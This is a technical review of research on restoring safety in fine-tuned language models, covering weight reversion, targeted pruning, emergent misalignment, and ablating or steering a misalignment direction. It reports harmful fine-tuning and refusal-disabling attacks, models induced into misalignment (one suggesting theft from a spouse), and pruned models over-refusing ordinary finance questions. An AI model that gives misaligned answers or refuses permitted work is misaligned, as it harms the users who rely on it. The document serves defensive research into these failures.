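Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of plain reversion in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They repaired 125 fine-tuned models, made by combining five open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters with five tasks and five levels of harmful data. They set each weight they restored to its exact value in the original model.

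Their method first runs 256 harmful prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model. It averages the activations for the last token of each prompt, two-thirds of the way up the layers, and measures how far apart the two averages point. The gradient of this gap shows which way each weight should move to close it. If $g$ is the gradient for a weight with original value $w$ and fine-tuned value $w_f$, the method restores the weight only when

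$$g \cdot (w_f - w) > 0$$

This means a small step to close the gap would also move the weight towards its old value. Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.52. The method can restore the weight if lowering it would help close the gap, but leaves it alone if raising it further would help. Unlike Antidote's score, this rule uses the sign of the weight's effect and ignores weights that fine-tuning never changed.

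Each round restores the weights with the largest gradients, up to 0.2% of all weights, so the default 20 rounds restore at most about 4%. On average, the share of harmful questions that the models answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9%. The average loss is small partly because the procedure stops if task performance drops by more than 5%. This check requires a test set for the task, which a company hosting other people's models may not have.

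For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector to the whole model. It lowered harm about as much but did much more damage on three of the five tasks. This supports the idea behind selective reversion, since both methods use information from the original model but RESTA changes far more weights.

The repairs worked better in some cases than in others. A Mistral 7B model fine-tuned with 1,500 harmful examples and then repaired for one task still answered 47.3% of the questions in HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests. The original Mistral had answered 35.5%, so most of that rate was present before fine-tuning.

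In other cases, the repaired model was safer than the original, which restoration alone would not explain. Yang and colleagues found a likely reason in Gemma 2B, where the cosine similarity between average activations on benign and harmful prompts was 0.81 in the original model and 0.97 in the repaired one. They read this as better recognition of harmful requests, but a model that represents both kinds of prompt almost alike might also refuse too many harmless ones. Task benchmarks would probably not reveal that, so a better test would be a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

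### How the methods fare in later comparisons

Repair methods often perform worse in independent tests. One example is Safe LoRA, an early method that works on whole layers. It compares each layer's LoRA update with the direction of the original safety training. If they differ too much, it projects the update back towards that direction. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Safe LoRA keeps safety close to the original model's. In Yi and colleagues' tests, however, it lowered the average harmful score on SST2 only from 61.1 to 53.1, and it cut accuracy on GSM8K from 51.0% to 27.2%.

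*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) also found Safe LoRA weak, cutting the success rate of harmful requests by only about a quarter, to 53.7%. Two other repairs left the rate at 43.6% and 46.8%. The paper's own method, which learns to translate damaged LoRA weights into safe ones, reached 10.5%. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data lowered the rate to 2.0%, but this requires access to the data before fine-tuning. Both papers proposed competing methods, so Safe LoRA may have been tuned less carefully than those methods.

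*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for comparing repairs under one protocol. The library includes NLSR and Antidote, but the paper's main comparisons don't report separate scores for them. One case study compares repairing the whole model uniformly with repairing each layer separately. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding a weak safety vector to the whole model raised the rate to 72.0%, with 50.0% accuracy on medical exam questions. A repair that treated each layer separately also reached 72.0%, but with 53.1% accuracy. These are single runs, so the three-point difference in accuracy is only suggestive.

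In a separate run, applying the whole-model patch at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. Adding a safety vector can push weights well past their original values, whereas reversion keeps each weight between its values in the original and fine-tuned models, both of which work.

Seth and colleagues also found that patches were less effective after severe damage. Training the same 3-billion-parameter model on code lowered its average refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, and a whole-model patch raised it only to 68.0%. Training the model to unlearn harmful content raised the rate to 99.1%, well above the original, so some of those refusals may be needless.

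*SLDR* reports a newer test of Antidote on Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for SST2. With 10% harmful data, Antidote lowered the harmful score from 11.4 to 1.6 but also lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 84.8%. It reduced accuracy just as much after clean fine-tuning, when the harmful score was already only 1.6. Deletion lowers accuracy even when there is nothing to repair, whereas a reversion method can, in principle, leave such a model unchanged. *SLDR*'s own method trains a small safety adapter on two layers and switches it on only for requests that look harmful. This brought the harmful score to zero with no loss of accuracy, but the unrepaired model still answers all other requests.

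Two other methods reuse the original model without reverting the fine-tuning update. *NeST* (2026) applies the original model's safety neurons to models fine-tuned from it. Across ten such models, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. It was 44.5% before any fine-tuning, so here too, most of the drop goes beyond restoring the original safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

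### When one weight does both jobs

Selective reversion works best if the changes that cause the harm are separate from those that serve the task. If a single change does both, undoing it to remove the harm also reduces the model's skill at the task.

Recalibration can sometimes avoid this problem. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and fine-tuning added 1 to the first weight. On task text both inputs equal 1. On harmful requests the first is 1 and the second is 0. The change adds 1 to the neuron's output in both cases, which helps on the task but causes harm on harmful requests. A repair can undo the change and add 1 to the second weight instead. The output on task text stays the same, but on harmful requests the extra 1 is gone.

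Suppose harmful requests also set both inputs to 1. Any correction that restores the output on task text will then restore it on harmful requests too. Changing the layer's weights can separate the two only if task text and harmful text produce sufficiently different activations. The least-squares correction above doesn't account for this, because it uses only task text. A safer version would also penalise changes to the output on harmful text.

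Some evidence suggests that real models contain such overlaps. When Yi and colleagues restored only layers 8 to 11 of Llama3-8B, they got the largest drop in harm, but accuracy on AGNEWS also fell substantially. Seth and colleagues cite *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) for the finding that updates for safety and for ability are not linearly separable. If that holds generally, no fixed set of directions in weight space will contain only the harm.

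Yang and colleagues handle the conflict by rolling back some of the repairs. After each round of repair, they run benign prompts from the task data through the model and look for restored weights that moved its activations away from the fine-tuned model's. They then return 20% of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values. Only nine of the 125 models needed this. Those nine often lost more than 3% of their task performance without rollback and about 2.5% or less with it. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the overlap was small enough to manage for these tasks.

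They also tried correcting the activations directly, by adding the difference between the two models' average activations on harmful prompts. In one model, which judging by its starting figures was a Llama 2 7B trained to detect AI-written abstracts, this lowered harmful answers from 56.4% to 20.1% and task performance from 94.3 to 86.6. A stronger version, which left out the part of the correction parallel to the average on benign prompts, lowered harmful answers to 3.4% but task performance to 74.3. Restoring weights in the same model lowered harmful answers to 0.1% and kept task performance at 90.3. Choosing individual weights to restore seems to have removed the harmful behavior with less damage to the task skill than applying one correction to every input.

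*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each weight change reduces safety, keeps the changes that help the task most while holding the total reduction under a limit, and adds a correction for the safety still lost. A change that both helps the task and harms safety can therefore stay if it is useful enough. The owner sets the limit according to how much harm they will accept in return.

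The overlap can also help the owner. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks was recognising toxic prompts, which probably draws on the same knowledge as refusal. After fine-tuning with 500 harmful examples, Qwen 7B scored 68.9 on this task. Restoring the original weights made the model safer and raised the score to 78.1.

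## How few weights carry harmful behaviour

Harmful behaviour is easiest to remove from a model if only a few weights carry it. Antidote's results gave little evidence of this, since the method pruned hundreds of millions of weights and the models still answered most harmful requests unsafely. In April 2026, Orgad and colleagues gave much stronger evidence in a preprint first titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. They sharply reduced harmful answers in three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters by zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. In the smallest model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

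They pruned ordinary safety-trained models, not damaged ones, to find out where the ability to give harmful answers is located. They present the pruning as a way to study the models, not as a safety measure ready for use.

### Scoring a weight by its effect on a harmful answer

The method is called B-TAP, short for Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning. It takes a harmful request together with a harmful answer, and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. The importance score of a weight $w$ is

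$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(w)$.

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.4. The score is −0.2, so zeroing the weight raises the loss on that answer by about 0.2. Since $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$, the model becomes about 18% less likely to give the answer. (A single weight in a real model usually matters far less than this.)

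If the gradient were +0.4 instead, the score would be +0.2, and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. Antidote gives both weights the same score. Orgad's team found that pruning weights with strongly positive scores made the models more harmful.

The team averaged each weight's scores over 412 harmful answers to requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Versions of the same models with their refusals disabled wrote the answers. A weight that makes one harmful answer more likely and another less likely gets an average near zero, so the ranking picks out weights that make many harmful answers more likely.

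The score is a straight-line estimate for one weight at a time. If a whole set $S$ of weights goes to zero, the change in the loss is closer to

$$-\sum_{i \in S} w_i g_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in S} w_i w_j H_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$ and $H_{ij}$ measures how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. B-TAP ignores the second sum. Two weights that can stand in for each other may both score near zero, even though removing the pair would matter a lot. The scores therefore only nominate weights, and the evidence comes from testing the model after the cut.

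### Protecting the weights that ordinary text needs

A harmful answer is still mostly ordinary English, so many of the weights that help produce it also help produce other text. Some are indispensable. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a few individual weights identified in earlier work raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model, from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In five other models, pruning weights chosen for their large size had no measurable effect, so size alone is a poor guide to which weights need protecting.

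B-TAP handles this with a second ranking. Orgad and colleagues scored every weight on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping. If $S^s(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ on harmful text and $S^u(p)$ the top fraction $p$ on benign text, the weights to prune are

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p)$$

that is, everything in the first set that is not in the second. A weight with a harmful score of −0.2 escapes if it also ranks near the top on benign text, and one with a harmful score of −0.15 goes if benign text hardly uses it.

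The team chose $p$ and $q$ separately for each model. They tried many pairs and considered only those that brought harm on 100 held-out AdvBench requests below a set level. From these, they kept the pair that gave the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

### How much harm the cut removes

The main test used five categories of request from HEx-PHI, including malware, hate speech and physical harm. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how readily the model complied and how much usable detail it gave. Safety-trained models refuse most such requests, so the team used attacks that get around refusals. Under a fairly mild attack, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.17 to 0.00 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

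These figures flatter the method somewhat, because pruning also made the models refuse more. Llama's refusal rate on plain harmful requests rose from 85% to 99%, so part of the drop could come from stronger refusals with the harmful ability intact behind them. A second, stronger attack disables the refusals first:

| Model | AdvBench, before pruning | AdvBench, after | HEx-PHI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
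| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The AdvBench columns show the best result the team found while losing no more than five percentage points on TriviaQA, and the AdvBench requests come from the same collection the team used to choose the weights. HEx-PHI is therefore the fairer test, and pruning worked much less well on it. Llama scored 0.67 before pruning, so pruning removed about half of the harm. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen probably started at around 0.7, since it scored 0.73 when the team pruned only the chosen weights in its first half. If so, roughly two-thirds of its harmful ability survived.

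The pruned models also had lower harmfulness scores than the originals under five other kinds of attack, with reductions ranging from 32% to over 99%. Of these attacks, fine-tuning on harmless instructions is the most relevant to accidental damage. After it, the unpruned Llama scored 0.30 and the pruned one 0.04. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen improved the least, scoring 0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it, which was the smallest reduction under any of the five attacks.

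Pruning weights linked to one kind of harmful answer also reduced other kinds. The team chose weights from one category of harmful answers, removed any examples that overlapped with a second category, and then tested on the second. Pruning the weights found from malware requests, for example, reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The transfer held for every pair of categories. The sets of weights also overlapped more with one another than with a set chosen from trivia answers. A general rise in refusals may explain some of the transfer, but the shared weights suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

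### Is it these weights in particular?

As a first control, Orgad and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen weights instead, matching each pruned weight with another of similar size in the same matrix. Across three random draws, neither harm nor general ability changed noticeably. This rules out the number of weights removed as the explanation for pruning's effect, but the test is easy to pass because almost any 40,000 weights in a model of 8 billion are unimportant.

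In the second, stricter control, the team left the top-ranked weights alone and pruned the same number from just below them in the ranking. This reduced harm, but always by less than pruning the top-ranked weights did. The difference was small under the mild attack and larger under the strong one, and it was larger in the Qwen models than in Llama. So the score ranks weights usefully, but harm also depends on weights further down the list, and there is no sharp cutoff between the harmful weights and the rest.

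To test whether the method could remove any ability this selectively, they also applied it to factual knowledge, choosing which weights to prune by scoring them on trivia answers. Factual accuracy and harmful ability fell together, roughly in proportion, in all three models. Pruning can therefore remove harmful ability while keeping most factual knowledge, but it can't do the reverse. They take this as a sign that harmful answers depend on a specialised set of weights. The result may partly reflect how answers were graded, since a harmful answer needs correct facts to score highly and a model that has forgotten its facts will do badly on both measures.

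A small set of weights that carries a harmful behaviour can also support a useful one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, applied B-TAP to a different fault, the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user seems to believe a wrong one. Zeroing only 1,000 weights in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters reduced the fault, even on new questions and new phrasings, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But the models also became worse at accepting corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When Shapira and colleagues searched for the weights behind this useful ability, they found about a third of the weights behind the fault among them. Their protected examples had contained no corrections from reliable sources, so the method didn't protect that ability, and standard benchmarks would not have revealed the loss.

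### Side effects near the harmful subjects

The results for harmful answers were similar. Scores on general benchmarks fell only a little, with TriviaQA accuracy dropping from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Llama also became worse at following instructions. To check for damage closer to the targeted behaviour, Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

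| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Apologised, then usually answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.0% | 1.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 0.5% | 45.9% |

A Llama model that refuses to answer seven in ten ordinary questions about money is useless as a financial assistant, even if it does well at trivia, whereas the Qwen models are only irritating to use.

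The team also reports that pruned models can still recognise harmful requests and explain what is wrong with them, once something stops them from refusing to discuss the subject. This is broadly right, but the pruned Llama model is biased towards calling requests harmful. It correctly labelled essentially all harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%. Explanations also got somewhat worse, falling from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen.

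### Necessary but not sufficient

If removing part of a model disables an ability, the ability depended on that part, but the part may not be enough to produce the ability on its own. The weights that B-TAP finds may therefore carry out only one small step in producing harmful answers, with the knowledge and most of the processing elsewhere in the model.

Even the claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful behaviour needs qualifying, because Llama kept about half of its harmful ability under the strongest test. They support a large share of the behaviour in these models, and other weights support the rest.

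Showing that the chosen weights are sufficient to cause the harmful behaviour would take a different experiment. One could copy only those weights from the harmful fine-tuned model into the safe original model and check whether that model becomes harmful. If it did, there would be good reason to think that reverting those weights alone could repair the fine-tuned model. Orgad's team did not try this.

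The researchers tested whether the weights behind each behaviour sit together in one part of the model. The refusal weights did. Pruning them in only five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of the model, weakened refusals as much as pruning them in every layer. The few weights behind harmful answers were scattered through the network. In Llama, matching the full effect required pruning them in half of the layers, and in the Qwen models no half was enough.

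This may help explain why Yi and colleagues got their largest drop in harm by restoring only layers 8 to 11 of Llama3-8B. A repair can restore refusals by changing a few layers, but removing the harmful ability itself probably requires changes across much more of the model.

Relearning also suggests that pruning doesn't remove everything behind the harmful behaviour. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, the models regained much of their ability to produce harmful answers. In four of the five pairs of answers they print, the pruned model's StrongREJECT score was only 0.07 to 0.15 lower than the score of an unpruned model given the same training, and in the fifth it was higher.

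They interpret the result more favourably, because some of the recovered answers had the format of a harmful reply but little usable content. A second judge model rated how much each answer would help a malicious user. The unpruned models' answers got a median score of 9 out of 10, while many more of the pruned models' answers scored low. Pruning therefore did damage the harmful ability, and the damage partly remained after retraining. Still, the retraining used only 30 examples, and anyone with the weights could use more.

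### What makes harm separable

How concentrated harmful behaviour is in a few weights seems to depend on how developers trained the model, so an owner may not be able to rely on this concentration in every model. With a loss of at most five points on TriviaQA, pruning reduced harm under the mild attack by 92% in the safety-trained Llama but by only 48% in the version before safety training.

OLMo-3-7B is useful here because its developers published the model at each stage of training:

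| Stage of OLMo-3-7B | Harm removed, mild attack | Harm removed, refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | not tested |
| Trained on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Then trained on preferred against rejected answers | 98% | 83% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After the first stage of safety training, pruning appeared effective, but most of the effect disappeared when refusals were disabled. Pruning removed much of the underlying harmful ability only after the preference stage. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed a similar pattern. Pruning removed 66% of its harm under the mild attack, but only 12% with refusals disabled.

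Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training first adds refusals and later concentrates the harmful ability in fewer weights. Their evidence for the second step comes from one sequence of models, and they say that establishing the cause would require a controlled study. The Qwen models fit this conclusion less well, because pruning worked about as well on the base versions (93% for both sizes) as on the safety-trained ones (96% and 94%). The team attributes this to the original training data, which probably contained examples of refusal, since the base versions already refused 40 to 48% of harmful requests.

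Model size also seems to matter. Under the mild attack, the team could not separate harmful behaviour from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, but the model lost considerable ability. The separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. I would not extrapolate this to much larger models.

 

The trend reverses on the harder tests. The 32-billion-parameter model kept more of its harmful ability than the 14-billion-parameter one, both with refusals disabled and after harmless fine-tuning. This may be partly because the team pruned a smaller share of the larger model's weights.

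The team chose the weights in models that were still intact. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of harmful answers may undo the separation, so that its harmful ability no longer depends on so few weights. That would make repair harder.

### Emergent misalignment: pruning before the damage

The same study tested emergent misalignment with three sets of 6,000 bad examples each: wrong medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice. Orgad and colleagues used 1,000 examples from each set to choose weights in the safe model, zeroed those weights, and then fine-tuned the model on the other 5,000. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment if it met the usual thresholds for alignment and coherence and its subject was outside the training domain.

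The cut was larger than before in some cases. The candidates for pruning were the top 0.001 to 0.002% of weights in the Qwen models and the top 0.004 to 0.01% in Llama, including protected weights that were then excluded.

Pruning the selected weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while pruning an equally large random set did not. In most cases, pruning weights selected using one subject worked about as well on models fine-tuned on another. In one example, a user who had had enough of their husband asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, what to do. The unpruned model suggested stealing from him, which got an alignment score of 0.07. The pruned model suggested couples therapy and scored 89.77.

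The effect is probably somewhat inflated when the pruning and the fine-tuning used the same subject, because the team chose the settings that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment in that case, subject to a limit of 10% on the loss of TriviaQA accuracy. The results across subjects are more convincing because the team didn't tune the settings to them. Pruning based on the extreme-sports examples also made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen significantly worse at coding, which the trivia questions didn't reveal.

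The pruned models still learned from the bad advice. A judge scored from 0 to 10 how strongly each model showed the behaviour in the training examples. The averages were 0.54 or lower before fine-tuning. Afterwards they were high, and nearly the same with and without pruning. So pruning kept the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but a pruned model trained on bad medical advice still gives bad medical advice, and most owners would want a repair to fix that as well.

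The experiment shows that pruning before fine-tuning can prevent misalignment, but not that pruning afterwards can repair it. Zeroing the weights first changes the model that fine-tuning starts from. After fine-tuning, the misalignment may depend on other weights, including ones that the training changed.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* gives some reason to expect this. It compares the main directions of several weight updates and finds the strongest overlap between a harmful update and one from training on mathematics. This doesn't contradict B-TAP, since a few tens of thousands of weights would barely affect the main directions of an update that changes billions. But it suggests that harmful fine-tuning changes the model in much the same places as useful fine-tuning, even if the ability it draws on is concentrated in a few weights.

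Nadaf prevented misalignment by deleting a few directions during fine-tuning. The choice of directions mattered, because deleting the same number of random ones left the misalignment rate almost unchanged, at 27.5%. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that discourages a model from strengthening a small, fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning. Across six training subjects, the method cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% with no loss of quality on the intended task. However, the misalignment returned when fine-tuning went on for long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

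## Projecting a misalignment direction out of a model's activations

Pruning and reversion change individual weights, but a harmful tendency may instead correspond to a direction in activation space, a pattern across thousands of numbers that no small set of weights produces alone. An engineer could then remove the tendency by subtracting the component along that direction from every activation vector. Nadaf prevented misalignment this way during fine-tuning, but on models that are already misaligned, the same operation has so far removed only part of the harm.

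### Finding the direction

The usual method is to compare averages. Researchers sample answers from a misaligned model, have a judge model sort them into misaligned and aligned ones, and record the residual stream at some layer while the model processes each answer. If $\mu_{\text{mis}}$ and $\mu_{\text{al}}$ are the average activations for the two groups, the direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{mis}} - \mu_{\text{al}}}{\|\mu_{\text{mis}} - \mu_{\text{al}}\|}$$

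Dividing the difference by its length gives $v$ a length of one, so the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along $v$.

The difference between the averages reflects everything that distinguishes the two groups of answers. If the misaligned answers are blunter, shorter or more often about money, $v$ will partly encode bluntness, length or money. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reduces this problem by comparing one misaligned and one aligned answer to each of 50 questions and weighting all answers equally, regardless of length. The paper still warns that the resulting direction may encode content or style, and uses the direction only to trace which attention heads contribute to it.

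Nadaf controls for wording more strictly. The model reads the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations can't come from the answer's words. The resulting directions still overlapped somewhat with directions for style (0.18) and topic (0.10), on a scale where 1 means complete overlap and random directions score about 0.002.

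The misalignment direction can also depend on the format of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, one with the advice written as ordinary conversation and the other with it written as code. The two models' misalignment directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.46. The models may have been misaligned in different ways, but the directions may also partly reflect the format.

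### Ablation and its permanent form

Direction ablation subtracts from each activation its component along $v$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this formula at every layer and token position, and gave an equivalent change to the weights. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream,

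$$W' = W - v\,v^{\top} W$$

These matrices are the token and position embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward networks. Any output biases need the same treatment. The two forms are equivalent because the residual stream is a sum of these outputs, so if none of them has a component along $v$, neither does the sum.

The weight edit adds no computation when the model runs, so an owner can distribute the repaired model as an ordinary file. It is much less local than pruning because it usually changes nearly every entry of each matrix it edits.

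The equivalence holds only when the ablation covers the whole model. Researchers often ablate a direction in just a few layers, which removes what earlier layers added along that direction, but later layers can add it back. Editing the weights of only those few layers would instead leave the earlier layers' contributions in place.

Setting the component to zero may also be harmful. Suppose it averages 6 on misaligned answers and 4 on aligned ones. Ablation moves both to 0, which is further from the aligned average than 6 is. Setting the component to 4 would change the activations less. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation may leave an activation meaningless, and found that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

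### Ablation and steering are different operations

Steering adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of $v$, whatever component was there before. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and compare ablation with subtracting $3v$ for two activations:

| Activation | Component along $v$ | After ablation | New component | After subtracting $3v$ | New component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |
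| (1, −0.75) | 0 | (1, −0.75) | 0 | (−0.8, −3.15) | −3 |

Ablation sets the first activation's component along the misalignment direction to zero and doesn't change the second activation, which has no such component. Steering pushes the first activation's component past zero and moves the second activation far in the opposite direction.

Steering can reduce misalignment in a finished model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than most models studied in this field, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering the model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, lowered misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, so at least half of the misalignment remained. Its honesty score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively,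 above the original model's 56.3%.

An owner also cannot simply increase the strength until the misalignment disappears. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which steering made Qwen3.5-27B misaligned. Misaligned answers were most common at a moderate strength and became rarer at higher strengths because the text degenerated.

### How much ablation removes

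In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied these operations in the most detail, mainly on Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. They usually sampled 800 answers per condition, 100 to each of eight questions unrelated to code. Their misalignment rate is the share of all answers, including incoherent ones, that were judged misaligned. A human rater who could not see the judge model's verdicts agreed with them on 176 of 200 answers.

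For the ablation test, they fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter instruct model on bad medical advice, updating all its weights, and estimated the direction from that model's own answers:

| Ablation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| Model's own direction, selected band of layers | 9.8% |
| Model's own direction, all layers | 3.1% |
| Random direction | about 22% |

In the selected band, ablation roughly halved misalignment without making the answers less coherent, but a model that still gives misaligned answers to one innocent question in ten is not fit for use. The random control shows that the choice of direction mattered. Ablation at all layers seems to reduce misalignment further, but it also made the answers less coherent, so part of the drop is spurious. The test covers only one fine-tuned model, although a second run gave nearly the same result (misalignment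 fell from 21.0% to 10.1%).

Li and colleagues found a larger relative reduction in misaligned answers from Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, also trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction at one layer cut the rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. In both studies, the direction had to come from the damaged model, since one taken from a model trained on insecure code did not help.

Drake and Eberstadt also built a direction without using a misaligned model. Following a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues, they compared the original instruct model's answers when told to be evil with its answers when told to be ethical. Ablating this direction in a selected band of layers left the medical model's misalignment rate at 27.3%, no better than before. Ablating it at every layer lowered the rate to 7.6%, but only 26% of the answers were coherent prose. About 29% of those coherent answers were misaligned,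 nearly the same as in the unrepaired model.

### Transplanting the direction

If ablating a direction reduces misalignment, adding it to an aligned model might produce misalignment. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to the activations of a second model. The two models shared only their pretraining, so the second could not have already learned the behaviour from the same fine-tuning.

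With the misalignment direction added, an average of 2.83% of the recipients' answers were misaligned across three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal size. In a larger test with 2,000 answers, the rates were 3.55% with the misalignment direction, 0.90% with a random one and 0.55% with nothing added. The misaligned answers occurred on all eight questions. On 20 questions not used to find the direction, the rates were 6.3%, 3.4% and 3.8%, respectively.

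The effect is small and depends on which model the direction is added to. Adding the insecure-code direction to the original instruct model produced no misaligned answers in 800. At the same strength, the direction built from evil and ethical instructions produced 11.5% misaligned answers. Ablating this second direction did not repair a misaligned model, even though adding it could cause misalignment in an aligned one.

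This is why a successful transplant is poor evidence that removing the direction will repair a model. There may be many ways to push a model into misbehaving, and the damaged model may use only some of them. Drake and Eberstadt's evidence that a misalignment direction is necessary and sufficient also relies on two different directions. They ablated one direction from the medical model, but their main transplants used another from models trained on insecure code. When they transplanted the medical direction, the effect was clearly distinguishable from the controls only at the highest strength.

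### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Whether fine-tuning makes use of such a direction seems to depend on the training data and on how many weights can change. Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA at rank 32 with full fine-tuning on the 32-billion-parameter instruct model:

| Training data | Misaligned, LoRA | Misaligned, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
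| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The figures for insecure code come from four pooled training runs, and the others come from one run each. LoRA on insecure code also produced misalignment in a fifth run, but not in one of the four pooled runs. Misaligned answers were more common at lower ranks, rising from 1.3% at rank 64 to 10.4% at rank 1.

The activations followed a similar pattern. LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code moved them towards the misalignment direction (a cosine of +0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them away from it (−0.10). On a second set of texts, both cosines were negative (−0.04 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning), so the finding that LoRA's cosine is higher is more reliable than the signs.

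Drake and Eberstadt explain this as a shortcut. A small LoRA update has little capacity to learn a specialised skill, but it can make insecure code more likely by strengthening a direction the model already associates with malicious characters. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Bad medical advice is already close to general malice, so learning it makes the model broadly misaligned under either method.

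To test the explanation, they measured how the training loss changed as they moved the original model's activations along the direction. The loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with roughly zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope was almost zero (−0.004), as the explanation predicts. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the code having security holes. The direction probably also encodes something useful for writing code in general.

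The training losses fit the explanation less well. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA, even with the same software and learning rate, so it can't have avoided the shortcut simply by fitting the data better. The pattern may also be specific to this model, because LoRA on insecure code caused hardly any misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and had a borderline effect on Gemma-2-27B.

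The comparison implies that ablating the misalignment direction can repair a damaged model only if the model uses that direction. An owner who knows only that the training data contained insecure code can't assume that it does.

### Steering away during training makes matters worse

One might expect to prevent misalignment by pushing the model away from the direction while it learns. Drake and Eberstadt tried this during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction at three middle layers throughout training, then removed the steering before testing. The figures are averages over three training runs at each size:

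| Model | No steering | Steering away | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5 to 19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

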